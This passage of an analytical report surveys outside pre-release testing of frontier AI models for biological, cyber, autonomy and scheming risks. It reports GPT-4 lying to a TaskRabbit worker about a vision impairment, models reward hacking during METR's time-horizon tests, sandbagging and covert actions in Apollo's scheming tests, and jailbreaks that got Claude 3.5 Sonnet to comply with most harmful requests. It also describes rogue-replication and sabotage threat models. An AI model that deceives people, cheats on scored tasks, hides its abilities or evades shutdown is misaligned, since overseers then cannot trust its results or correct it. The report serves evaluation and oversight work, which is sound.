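Whether to count the NNSA partnership matters most for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic states that it did no uplift studies or external expert red-teaming for that model. It relied instead on the similarity between the model's automated scores and those of Opus 4 and 4.1, which already had ASL-3 safeguards. That is a sensible way to decide whether a model needs the same protections as its predecessor, but it leaves CBRN for Sonnet 4.5 rated "internal only". Counting the partnership would raise the rating to "named only".

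Other developers disclosed less about outside testing than Anthropic and OpenAI did. Google did not name its CBRN testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Future of Life Institute researchers found no mention of outside testing for Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 or Qwen3-Max.

### What the cards leave out of biology and chemistry tests

Developers run most of the biological and chemical tests themselves, so outsiders can judge those tests only from what the cards disclose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting such tests, with 28 criteria in six categories: why the test is relevant to a threat, how its makers built and scored it, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, what it was compared with, and how the developer interpreted the result. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so the effective total is 23.

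In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the standard to the cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards partly because they were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of them gave separate scores. All three then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object.

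Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one card, and eight were fully met by at least one. Individual tests met fewer. The best-documented test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria in the o3 card, 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 card, and 5 of 19 in the Gemini card.

No card met the other seven criteria. None included a sample question, even a redacted one. The Opus 4 card states that Deloitte's 33 questions concern biological weapons, but not whether they ask for simple facts or complicated planning. None of the cards fully described the prompts, tools and number of attempts behind a score. None specified what combination of results would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would weigh the results together. That July, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute had complained that companies usually omit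 the reasoning that connects a test to the risk.

All three cards used a version of SecureBio's virology test. Only Google published a margin of error, and only OpenAI and Anthropic published a human score for comparison. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's six biology and chemistry results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the others. Their comparison is imperfect because the human virology score came from a harder format. Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with experts.

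OpenAI's choice of test format hid a difference between o1 and o3. Both models scored 59% on the easier version OpenAI used, in which the model picks a single answer. When SecureBio later tested them on the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did state which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the system card came out, so the problem is less that OpenAI concealed something than that it did not explain what the easier format could not detect.

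STREAM covers only benchmarks. It excludes the Opus 4 trial and red-teaming by Deloitte or CAISI, so the comparison does not show how well the cards report the work that outsiders did themselves.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The large experiment that Casagrande had found missing in 2023 took place in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a working laboratory to attempt five ordinary tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the usual safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous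 exchanges). The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences on individual tasks in the full group.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

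The participants' experience may help explain why the models' high test scores did not lead to completed work. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often supplied the wrong genetic sequences and materials for a task that depended on them. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Benchmark questions come from experts who have already identified the problem, while a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer.

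The results are compatible with Anthropic's ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4, because Anthropic compared marks for written plans, while Hong and colleagues compared completed laboratory work. They do suggest that a large advantage in written planning can shrink considerably in the laboratory. An earlier laboratory pilot at Anthropic also found no uplift, but it had only eight participants and used fairly basic procedures. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case, because newer models, specialised tools and more practised users could all do better.

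The trial had some ties to the industry. The Frontier Model Forum and the nonprofit Sentinel Bio helped fund it, and each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, though neither controlled the design. It is very probably the study that Anthropic said in September 2025 it was co-sponsoring through the Forum. It may also be the Panoplia Laboratories trial that the Future of Life Institute has cited, but this is unclear because most of the trial's authors give their affiliation as a group called Active Site.

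The trial began after Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 were released, so it does not change their labels. Its results appeared in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic had to decide on safeguards for Opus 4. Developers usually give outsiders a few days or weeks to test a model before launch, which is too short for an eight-week experiment, so evidence of this quality is likely to arrive after the models are already in use.

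## Cyberattack capability

Cyberattack capability is easier to test directly than biological capability. The tester builds a target on its own computers, lets the model attack it, and has a program check the result. A biology test can measure what a model knows, but finding out whether the model's advice works takes a laboratory.

### Puzzles, simulated networks and software flaws

The most common test is the capture-the-flag challenge, a format borrowed from competitions between human teams. The tester hides a string of text, called the "flag", in a computer system, and the model has to find it. The string is usually random, so the model is very unlikely to guess it.

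The model works as an agent. Software gives it the task and a list of tools, runs each command it proposes on an isolated virtual machine, and returns the output, until the model finds the flag or runs out of steps. Testers often report "Pass@10", the share of challenges that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. This measure is reasonable when an attacker can tell immediately whether an attempt worked and try again, but it overstates the model's capability when failed attempts would alert someone.

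Solving such a challenge shows that a model can complete a self-contained technical task. But the designers guarantee that a solution exists, and usually no defender is trying to stop the intruder.

Testing a model on a simulated network, or cyber range, is closer to a real intrusion than testing it on puzzles. The model starts on one machine and has to reach a target elsewhere, without knowing where the weaknesses are or in what order to use them. Results can differ greatly from those on puzzles. In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, o3 solved 59% of professional-level puzzles when it had 12 attempts at each, but neither o3 nor o4-mini could complete OpenAI's realistic network scenarios unless staff supplied part of the solution as code.

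In a vulnerability search, the model looks for a flaw in software and often has to write code that exploits it. If the flaw is already public, the model may partly be reproducing the answer from its training data. Finding an unknown flaw in widely used software is much stronger evidence of skill, but a failed search is hard to interpret because there may have been no flaw to find. Defenders need the same ability, so a high score alone does not show that attackers gain more than defenders.

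### The joint government tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published their test results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was the first time they had shared results of parallel tests on an unreleased model, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The tests covered cyberattack capability, biology, software and AI development, and safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tests and compared the model with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and, in some tests, o1-preview.

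The British institute set 47 cyber challenges, 15 of them public and 32 private. Private challenges are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. Experts rated each challenge by the skill it required, from none to that of a well-resourced state. The upgraded Claude solved 90% of the challenges rated "technical non-expert", which a software engineer with no security background might manage. It solved 36% of those rated "apprentice", meaning one to three years of professional experience.

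Staff then gave the model hints and corrections on three challenges it had failed. It often identified part of the problem but still could not finish any of the three. Testing the model with help matters because a real attacker would also step in when it got stuck.

The American institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions. Claude solved 32.5% within ten attempts, against 35% for the best comparison model, a difference smaller than the measurement error. Cybench also records how long the first human team took to solve each challenge, and Claude solved none of the 16 that took more than 75 minutes.

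In biology, the American institute used five sets of multiple-choice questions on practical research. Claude scored well below human experts on three sets, about the same as them on reading data tables, and slightly above them on DNA and protein sequences, where it had software tools. The questions covered ordinary laboratory work, not knowledge of weapons. The British institute withheld its biology findings.

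To test AI development, the American institute had Claude improve nine machine-learning systems. Claude averaged 57% on a scale where 0% was the starting point and 100% was the best human result. The British institute set tasks in software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning, many of them adapted from METR's tasks.

The safeguard results were the most worrying. Both institutes tried jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Without a jailbreak, 98% of Claude's answers to the American institute's harmful requests got the lowest score for helpfulness. With each of four jailbreaks, at least half the answers scored 4 or 5 out of 5.

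The British institute tested the new model with a jailbreak it had written for the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the jailbreak unchanged, the model complied with 77.8% of requests from a public test set on the first attempt and 97.8% within five. The jailbreak did not noticeably reduce the model's capability, as accuracy on difficult science questions was 60.1% with it and 60.6% without. The institute judged that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, which it said was consistent with earlier research on other companies' systems.

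Both institutes tested a pre-release version of the model for a limited period. They called their findings preliminary and said the results did not indicate whether the model was safe to release. They had tuned their agent software mainly to Claude, which could make rival models look worse. But they spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost, so a user with a larger budget might get better results from the model.

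Anthropic received the initial findings before launch, but its *Model Card Addendum* contains none of them. The addendum names the two institutes and METR as outside partners, but it provides no cyber scores and gives only Anthropic's own conclusions, including that the model had improved at certain kinds of capture-the-flag challenge.

The omission matters most for safeguards. The addendum gives a correct refusal rate of 89.2% on a set of toxic prompts. That figure measures refusals when users make no effort to get around them, so readers would not learn from it that known jailbreaks worked in most cases. The institutes published their report on 19 November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model.

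### The joint tests of o1

The institutes published their second joint report on 18 December 2024, 13 days after OpenAI released o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered cyberattack, biology, and software and AI development, but this time not safeguards. The version of o1 they tested lacked some of the protections planned for release. It also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so staff adapted their agent software to help it recover from errors. The institutes warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher.

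US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* credits specialists from other US agencies with helping US AISI. Those from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped on cyber, and those from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped on biology. The cyber specialists read transcripts of the model's attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were.

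The table compares the main results from both reports. "Best other" is the highest score among the comparison models in the same round of testing.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best other, November | o1 | Best other, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, ten attempts (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Non-expert cyber challenges, ten attempts (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Apprentice cyber challenges, ten attempts (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
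| Improving machine-learning systems (US) | 57% | 46% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| Machine-learning tasks (UK) | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

These figures come from the detailed results. The reports' summaries differ in two places. They list 48% instead of 46% for the best other model at improving machine-learning systems in November, and 46% instead of 36% for o1 on apprentice challenges.

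o1 stood out only on Cybench. It solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. Like Claude, it solved none of the 16 that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes. It also kept solving further challenges late in its allowance of 100 steps, after the other models had largely stopped making progress. Claude, by contrast, had lost less than one percentage point in November when the American institute counted only its first 50 steps.

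On biology, o1 scored below human experts on four of the five question sets and about level with them on data tables. When the American institute removed the multiple-choice options from some of the sequence questions, scores generally fell, which suggests that the options had been helping models somewhat. The British institute again withheld its biology findings.

Small differences in the table mean very little. The institutes retested the upgraded Claude in December as a comparison model, and its score on apprentice challenges was 46%, up from 36% a month earlier. Its score for improving machine-learning systems fell from 57% to 49%. The institutes had changed some details between the two rounds, such as the number of attempts and the limit on steps. The December round also had only 13 apprentice challenges, so each was worth almost eight percentage points.

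Neither report covered social engineering, which means deceiving people into handing over access. This excludes phishing emails, one of the most obvious ways for a criminal of modest skill to use a language model. The British institute also ran no tests on critical infrastructure and had very few challenges above apprentice level. It said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time available. The reports are good evidence about a fairly narrow set of technical skills but not about fraud or attacks by states.

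### Pattern Labs and Irregular

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini included cyberattack capability scores from an outside tester. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, set 36 challenges across its three categories.

| Result | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, average success | 51% | 51% |
| Network attack simulation, average success | 29% | 25% |
| Vulnerability discovery and exploitation, average success | 29% | 34% |
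| Easy challenges solved | 16 of 19 | 14 of 19 |
| Medium challenges solved | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Hard challenges solved | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Each model solved 23 of the 36 challenges. The average success rates are lower, probably because they include failed attempts at challenges the model solved on another try.

Four hard challenges are too few to establish the upper limit of the models' ability, but Pattern Labs' observations of how the models failed make its conclusion more convincing. The models sometimes planned well, then treated a minor setback as a disaster and changed their whole strategy. Irregular adds in its own account that they sometimes found a key piece of information and then ignored it. An attack that depends on many steps in sequence is unlikely to succeed with mistakes like these.

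In the system card, Pattern Labs concludes that o3 would give "only limited assistance to a moderately skilled cyberoffensive operator", while on its own site the firm says that the models "do not pose a significant risk as a cyber-offensive tool". The card's wording is more careful because it covers only moderately skilled users and leaves open how much a beginner or a top expert would gain.

OpenAI's own tests used different challenges from the outside testers' but supported the same conclusion about o3. OpenAI decided that neither model reached the "High" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework.

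OpenAI hired Irregular again for GPT-5. Irregular says it used its internal suite of challenges, which again covered evasion, network exploitation and vulnerability discovery, and combined scores with a close reading of what the model did. Using the same categories for successive models lets outsiders, as well as the developer, follow how abilities change.

### Outside cyber results by release

Anthropic's 2025 cards report results from large suites of cyber challenges that Anthropic ran itself. The results give readers plenty of data for comparing successive Claude models, but no independent check on Anthropic's choice of challenges, agent software or number of attempts. Claude's shifting scores in the two government reports show how much these choices might matter. The results also had less formal weight than OpenAI's, because Anthropic's framework had no set capability threshold for cyberattack.

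The table lists the named outside cyber testers for five releases.

| Release | Outside cyber testers | Where their findings appear | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | US and UK institutes | The institutes' report, not the card | Reported |
| o1 | US and UK institutes | The institutes' report | Reported |
| o3 and o4-mini | Pattern Labs; US and UK institutes | The card, for Pattern Labs only | Reported |
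| Claude Opus 4 | US and UK institutes | Nowhere public | Named only |
| GPT-5 | Pattern Labs | The card | Reported |

GPT-5.2, from December 2025, also had outside cyber testing. OpenAI gave it a separate section of the card, less than a page long.

As with CBRN weapons, the great majority of published outside findings on cyber capability concern two companies' models. The findings on Anthropic's models come from a government report that Anthropic's system card did not summarise.

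### Cyber testing since GPT-5.2

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models first completed expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience, in 2025. In 2023 the best models could complete only apprentice-level tasks. These levels are only loosely comparable with those in the joint reports, because the institute now defines an apprentice as someone with less than a year's experience, rather than one to three years. Still, the 2024 test suite for o1 had only two expert-level challenges, too few to measure this progress well.

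In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first of OpenAI's general-purpose models to launch with safeguards for "High" cyber capability, a level o3 had not reached. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) again has a section on external cyber evaluations. OpenAI's internal testing has also grown, from two types of cyber test for o3 to at least four in the GPT-5.5 card.

Outside testers have also moved towards longer attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 for programming, found strong performance on separate problems, particularly finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The model knew the individual techniques but could not reliably put them in order and adapt them over a long operation. Irregular thought the main danger was still help with particular tasks, but cautioned that different agent software might bring out more capability. The British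 institute later got better results with a larger budget, which suggests the caution was justified.

Irregular has since examined GLM-5.2, a Chinese model and a successor to the GLM-4.6 in the sample. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* rates its overall cyber ability as roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, though GLM-5.2 was less reliable. Its technical depth was comparable on tasks with clear limits, but it solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, a suite that requires long chains of dependent steps. The three American models did better on that suite, a gap that a tester using only short puzzles could easily have missed.

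## Autonomy, self-replication and AI research

Long cyberattacks depend on a more general ability to carry out complicated tasks without anyone correcting mistakes. Outside testers first examined this ability because a model that could operate on its own might copy itself beyond anyone's control. They later began to address a second concern, that models might take over the research that produces their successors.

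### The 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude

In 2023, ARC Evals, the team that became METR, defined autonomous replication on its website as a model's ability to survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. To test for this, staff ran a model as an agent with a remote server and a web browser, and simulated any step that could do real harm. If the model sent a phishing email, for example, a researcher received it and replied as the victim might have.

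According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, ARC tested several early versions of GPT-4 but had no access to the final one and could not fine-tune the model for the tasks. The tasks included setting up an open-source language model on a new server, hiding traces on the current one, and hiring people through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. In the best-known episode, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the solution.

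ARC found these versions "ineffective" at replicating themselves. But OpenAI acknowledged that the launched model could handle longer texts and solve problems better, and that these improvements were relevant to what had limited the early versions. It said a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning. GPT-4 is therefore labelled "reported" for autonomy, with a note that the test covered early checkpoints.

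*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the method in more detail. The researchers chose 12 tasks they thought easier than replication, from finding a password in a file system to stealing a student's university login by phishing. A model that failed these tasks would be very unlikely to manage replication. They built four agents (one on a pre-release GPT-4, two on the public version of March 2023 and one on Claude 1.3) and ran 48 attempts in total.

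The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one phishing attempt, an agent took more than a hundred actions but researched a different person with the same name as the target. Staff had to override ten refusals in that run, for example by replacing "I cannot complete this task" with a promise to make a plan. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from being able to replicate, but warned that better software or fine-tuning could make them much stronger. They did not think the tests gave good assurance about the next generation of models.

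There is much less evidence for Claude 2. AI Lab Watch lists it as a model that ARC tested before release, but the published results are for Claude 1.3. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) confirms that ARC tested the company's models for the ability to gather resources, copy themselves and become hard to shut down, but it doesn't name a version. Claude 2 can therefore be classified as "named only" at best.

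Anthropic had expected the collaboration to be straightforward, but ended up assigning staff to it full-time. After reading ARC's final report, it thought it could have helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about the method beforehand. Getting a model to perform near its limits is hard, and the companies have much of the expertise. ARC did not think it had yet completed "an authoritative evaluation" of any model.

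### The gap and METR's return

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organization's evaluation reports with their dates and marks each as a partnership with the developer or as independent. The list has no entries between "GPT-4 and Claude" on 17 March 2023 and GPT-4o on 7 August 2024, a gap of almost 17 months in which Claude 3 and the first two Gemini generations came out. This gap is consistent with AI Lab Watch's finding that METR had lost its early access, though a test of Claude 2 would shorten it by a few months.

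METR spent part of this time building harder tests. It offered a bounty for new tasks in December 2023, and by May 2024 it was hiring machine-learning engineers for a project on AI research.

The table sets the partnership reports from the rest of the period beside the models' release dates.

| Model | Model released | METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 7 August 2024 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 |
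| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 20 June 2024 | 30 October 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 22 October 2024 | 31 January 2025 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 31 January 2025 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 |

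The o1-preview report came out on launch day, so METR must have had access before release by September 2024 at the latest. The GPT-4o report appeared three months after launch, so the test it describes could have taken place before or after release. It is also unclear whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested before or after its launch.

From GPT-4.5 onwards, METR's reports on OpenAI's models all appeared on launch day. Its access to Anthropic's models looks much less consistent. The next Claude model after Claude 3.7 Sonnet on METR's list of partnerships is Opus 5.5, in September 2026. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions evaluations of Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Grok 4, but METR does not list them as partnerships or say when it ran them, so they can't support a label. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, is not on the list either.

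METR takes no payment for this work, although developers do give it free access to their models.

### How the time horizon works

The 2023 tests gave only a yes-or-no result, which was no for every model, so they revealed little about how fast models were approaching dangerous capabilities. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon, a continuous measure meant to work for both weak and strong models.

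The initial set contained 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a financial program run much faster on specialised chips takes eight hours.

Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempted most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the professionals who succeeded, though researchers estimated the time for 21 tasks. Each model attempted every task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure.

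The last step is to fit a curve of success against task length. If *t* is the length of a task, *h* the model's time horizon and *β* the steepness of its curve, the predicted chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When *t* equals *h*, *t*/*h* is 1 and the chance of success is 1/2, whatever the value of *β*. The time horizon is therefore the task length at which the curve predicts 50% success.

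Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20% of its attempts at four-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall by a factor of 16, from 4:1 to 1:4, as the tasks become 16 times longer, so *β* is 1. The odds are even at one hour, which is four times 15 minutes and a quarter of four hours. The model's time horizon is therefore one hour, even if it never attempted a task of exactly that length. The same curve predicts 67% success on half-hour tasks and 33% on two-hour tasks.

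A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at half of the tasks that take a human an hour, though it may finish them much sooner. The real models could reach 80% success only on tasks four to six times shorter.

By this measure, Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for o3. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months. They were more confident in this trend than in any single model's figure, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' estimates together.

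Estimates of task length also depend heavily on who is timed. On a small set of METR's own programming problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' success matched predictions based on the contractors' times. Models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those without clear feedback.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another problem when they reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a fixed relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for models. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

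### OpenAI's models, from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR placed GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1, which agreed with OpenAI's own results. But METR ran GPT-4.5 with agent software tuned for o1, so the comparison may have been slightly unfair to GPT-4.5.

METR had 15 days to test earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini. It called this "a relatively short time" and said it had used only simple agent software, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It expected more effort to produce higher scores.

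The GPT-5 test was more ambitious because METR tried to judge the risk as well as measure the ability. The Future of Life Institute lists the test's three subjects as automation of AI research, rogue replication and strategic sabotage. For automation of AI research, METR's threshold was AI that makes researchers more than ten times faster or otherwise causes a very rapid rise in AI capability. Rogue replication means a model can acquire the resources it needs to run independently of people and keep them when people try to shut it down. This is harder than the 2023 version because the model would have to resist fraud investigators and the police. Strategic sabotage means a model undermines work inside the company that built it.

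METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 26 minutes at an 80% success rate. It judged that modest further development of similar models was unlikely to lead to automated AI research or rogue replication.

In November 2025 METR repeated the exercise for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model outside the sample. This time it left out sabotage inside the company, because assessing it convincingly might require much deeper cooperation with the developer. The test nominally lasted two weeks, but on the ninth day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

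The new model's horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to almost 6 hours. Part of the uncertainty came from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. A monitor built on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 attempts, and reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating and counted them as failures. METR also found seven tasks that were broken or unfair to the model. It published how its treatment of the cheating attempts and the seven tasks affected the estimate.

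| Scoring | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure (the main estimate) | 2 h 42 min |
| The same, without the seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating counts as success | about 3 h 50 min |
| Cheating counts as success, without the seven faulty tasks | about 5 h 15 min |

Fourteen attempts, about 4% of those the monitor checked, were enough to change the estimate by more than an hour. METR had little reason to worry about this because even five hours was far below the level that concerned it. In June 2026, METR (2026) had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's final checkpoint, a version with fewer restrictions, and the model's raw reasoning, but found that the time horizon depended heavily on how it scored the attempts.

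### The assumptions behind "low risk"

In its conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR forecast what OpenAI might build over the following six months. It calculated how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing, allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had an equally capable model 60 days earlier, and made a pessimistic projection of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that any reasonable version of the calculation would give less than 20 hours, and that catastrophic risk from either threat would require a longer horizon than that.

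METR called the projection very uncertain because an exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend. METR had also been making such forecasts for only about eight months.

Inferring risk from a time horizon requires judgement. METR argues that agents do better on its tasks than in ordinary life, where models that could solve hour-long coding problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. It also argues that a tenfold speed-up would need almost complete automation, because checking an AI's code in detail often takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. These arguments are plausible, but they are not measurements, and they weaken as models become more reliable.

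METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI, which it assumed were true and did not verify independently. It introduced a checklist of these assurances for GPT-5 and used one again in November. OpenAI stated that it had not suppressed the relevant abilities, had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. The second assurance matters because METR searched the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and finding none would have proved little if OpenAI had trained the model to hide them.

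The checklist is better than testing a model without knowing how the company made it, and it puts OpenAI on record. But an outside conclusion that depends on the developer's word is only partly independent. METR acknowledges this and OpenAI's legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. It says that it changed no conclusions as a result of OpenAI's review, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

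### Was AI research itself tested?

Outsiders tested models on parts of AI research before release, but did not test whether a model speeds up a company's research as a whole. METR's suite includes seven research-engineering tasks called RE-Bench, each of which takes an expert eight hours. The American institute's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 similarly asked the models to improve nine machine-learning systems. In both, the testers chose the problems and defined success in advance. The tests therefore hardly measure whether a model can decide which problems are worth the effort or whether a surprising result is real, which is much of a researcher's work.

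A 2025 METR trial shows that task scores can be misleading. Experienced open-source programmers worked on their own projects with and without AI tools. They took 19% longer with the tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. When METR gave some of the same work to an AI agent, its code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed human review.

The trial studied programmers outside the AI companies using public tools from early 2025, so it doesn't show how much an unreleased model helped OpenAI's researchers. Only the companies can observe that directly. METR has since reviewed the sections on automated research in two of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports. These reviews bring outsiders closer to the evidence, but under the counting rule, reviewing a company's account is not a test of the model.

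### Developers running METR's tasks

Developers sometimes run METR's tasks themselves, so a card that names METR does not always report testing by METR. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model succeeded in none of 10 trials on METR's machine-learning tasks. OpenAI ran these trials itself, as well as 100 trials on replication tasks, none of which succeeded. Anthropic also ran METR tasks itself for Claude Opus 4, and Google ran RE-Bench for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

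Anthropic argued in 2023 that a developer knows best how to get the most out of its own model, which supports this arrangement. METR's experience with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is evidence against it. When METR ran a similar set of tasks with OpenAI's Codex agent software, it estimated a time horizon of less than an hour, far below what METR's own software achieved. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different kind of work. A developer that ran METR's tasks only with its own product could therefore unintentionally understate the model's ability.

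Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had outside testing for autonomy besides the in-house runs, so neither is classed as "internal only". Opus 4 is "named only" because the British and American institutes examined its autonomous capabilities but Anthropic published no separate findings from them. Gemini 2.5 Pro is "unnamed" because, according to the Future of Life Institute, Google paid outside groups to test autonomous systems, among other subjects, but did not identify them. At least one group had continuous access for three to five weeks, longer than METR had for o3. Google's own experts then rated how serious the results were and wrote the reports.

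## Deception, scheming and sabotage

A model that hides its abilities from testers could make results in every other risk domain misleading. Testing for scheming is harder than testing skill at biology or hacking. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that most evaluations measure what a model can do, while tests for scheming must establish whether it will misbehave when it has the chance.

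### Ability and tendency

Scheming tests can measure whether a model is able to deceive when it has a reason to, and whether it tends to deceive. A model that has the ability but not the tendency is less of an immediate danger, though a user's instructions or further training could give it a motive.

Apollo Research has done most of the outside testing, using settings in which deception would help a model reach its goal. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, a joint study with Apollo, counts "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. Counting these is a practical substitute for measuring scheming itself, because a tester can see from a transcript that a model falsified a report but can't see a hidden aim.

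It is hard to tell whether Apollo Research's results measure a model's ability to scheme or its inclination to do so. In some of the tests in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, Apollo told the model that nothing matters except its goal, while in others it stated the goal without emphasis. Apollo originally expected the strong wording to override a model's tendencies, so that the test would measure only ability. But a model that schemes in 70% of runs may be more inclined to scheme than one that schemes in 30%, without being any better at it. Any rate above zero shows that a model can scheme in these settings, but a rate of zero doesn't show that it can't.

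The suite has only one clean measure of tendency, a sandbagging test in which Apollo gives the model no goal. If a model deliberately underperforms on that test, the aim must have come from its training.

| Model | Outside tester | Version | Question addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Apollo | Pre-release | Mainly ability |
| o3 and o4-mini | Apollo | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | Both, but ability alone for sabotage of other AI systems |
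| Claude Opus 4 | Apollo | Early checkpoint | Both |
| GPT-5 | Apollo | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | Both |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo | Pre-release checkpoint | Both |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK institute | Pre-release checkpoint | Mainly tendency |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK institute | Pre-release checkpoint | Tendency |

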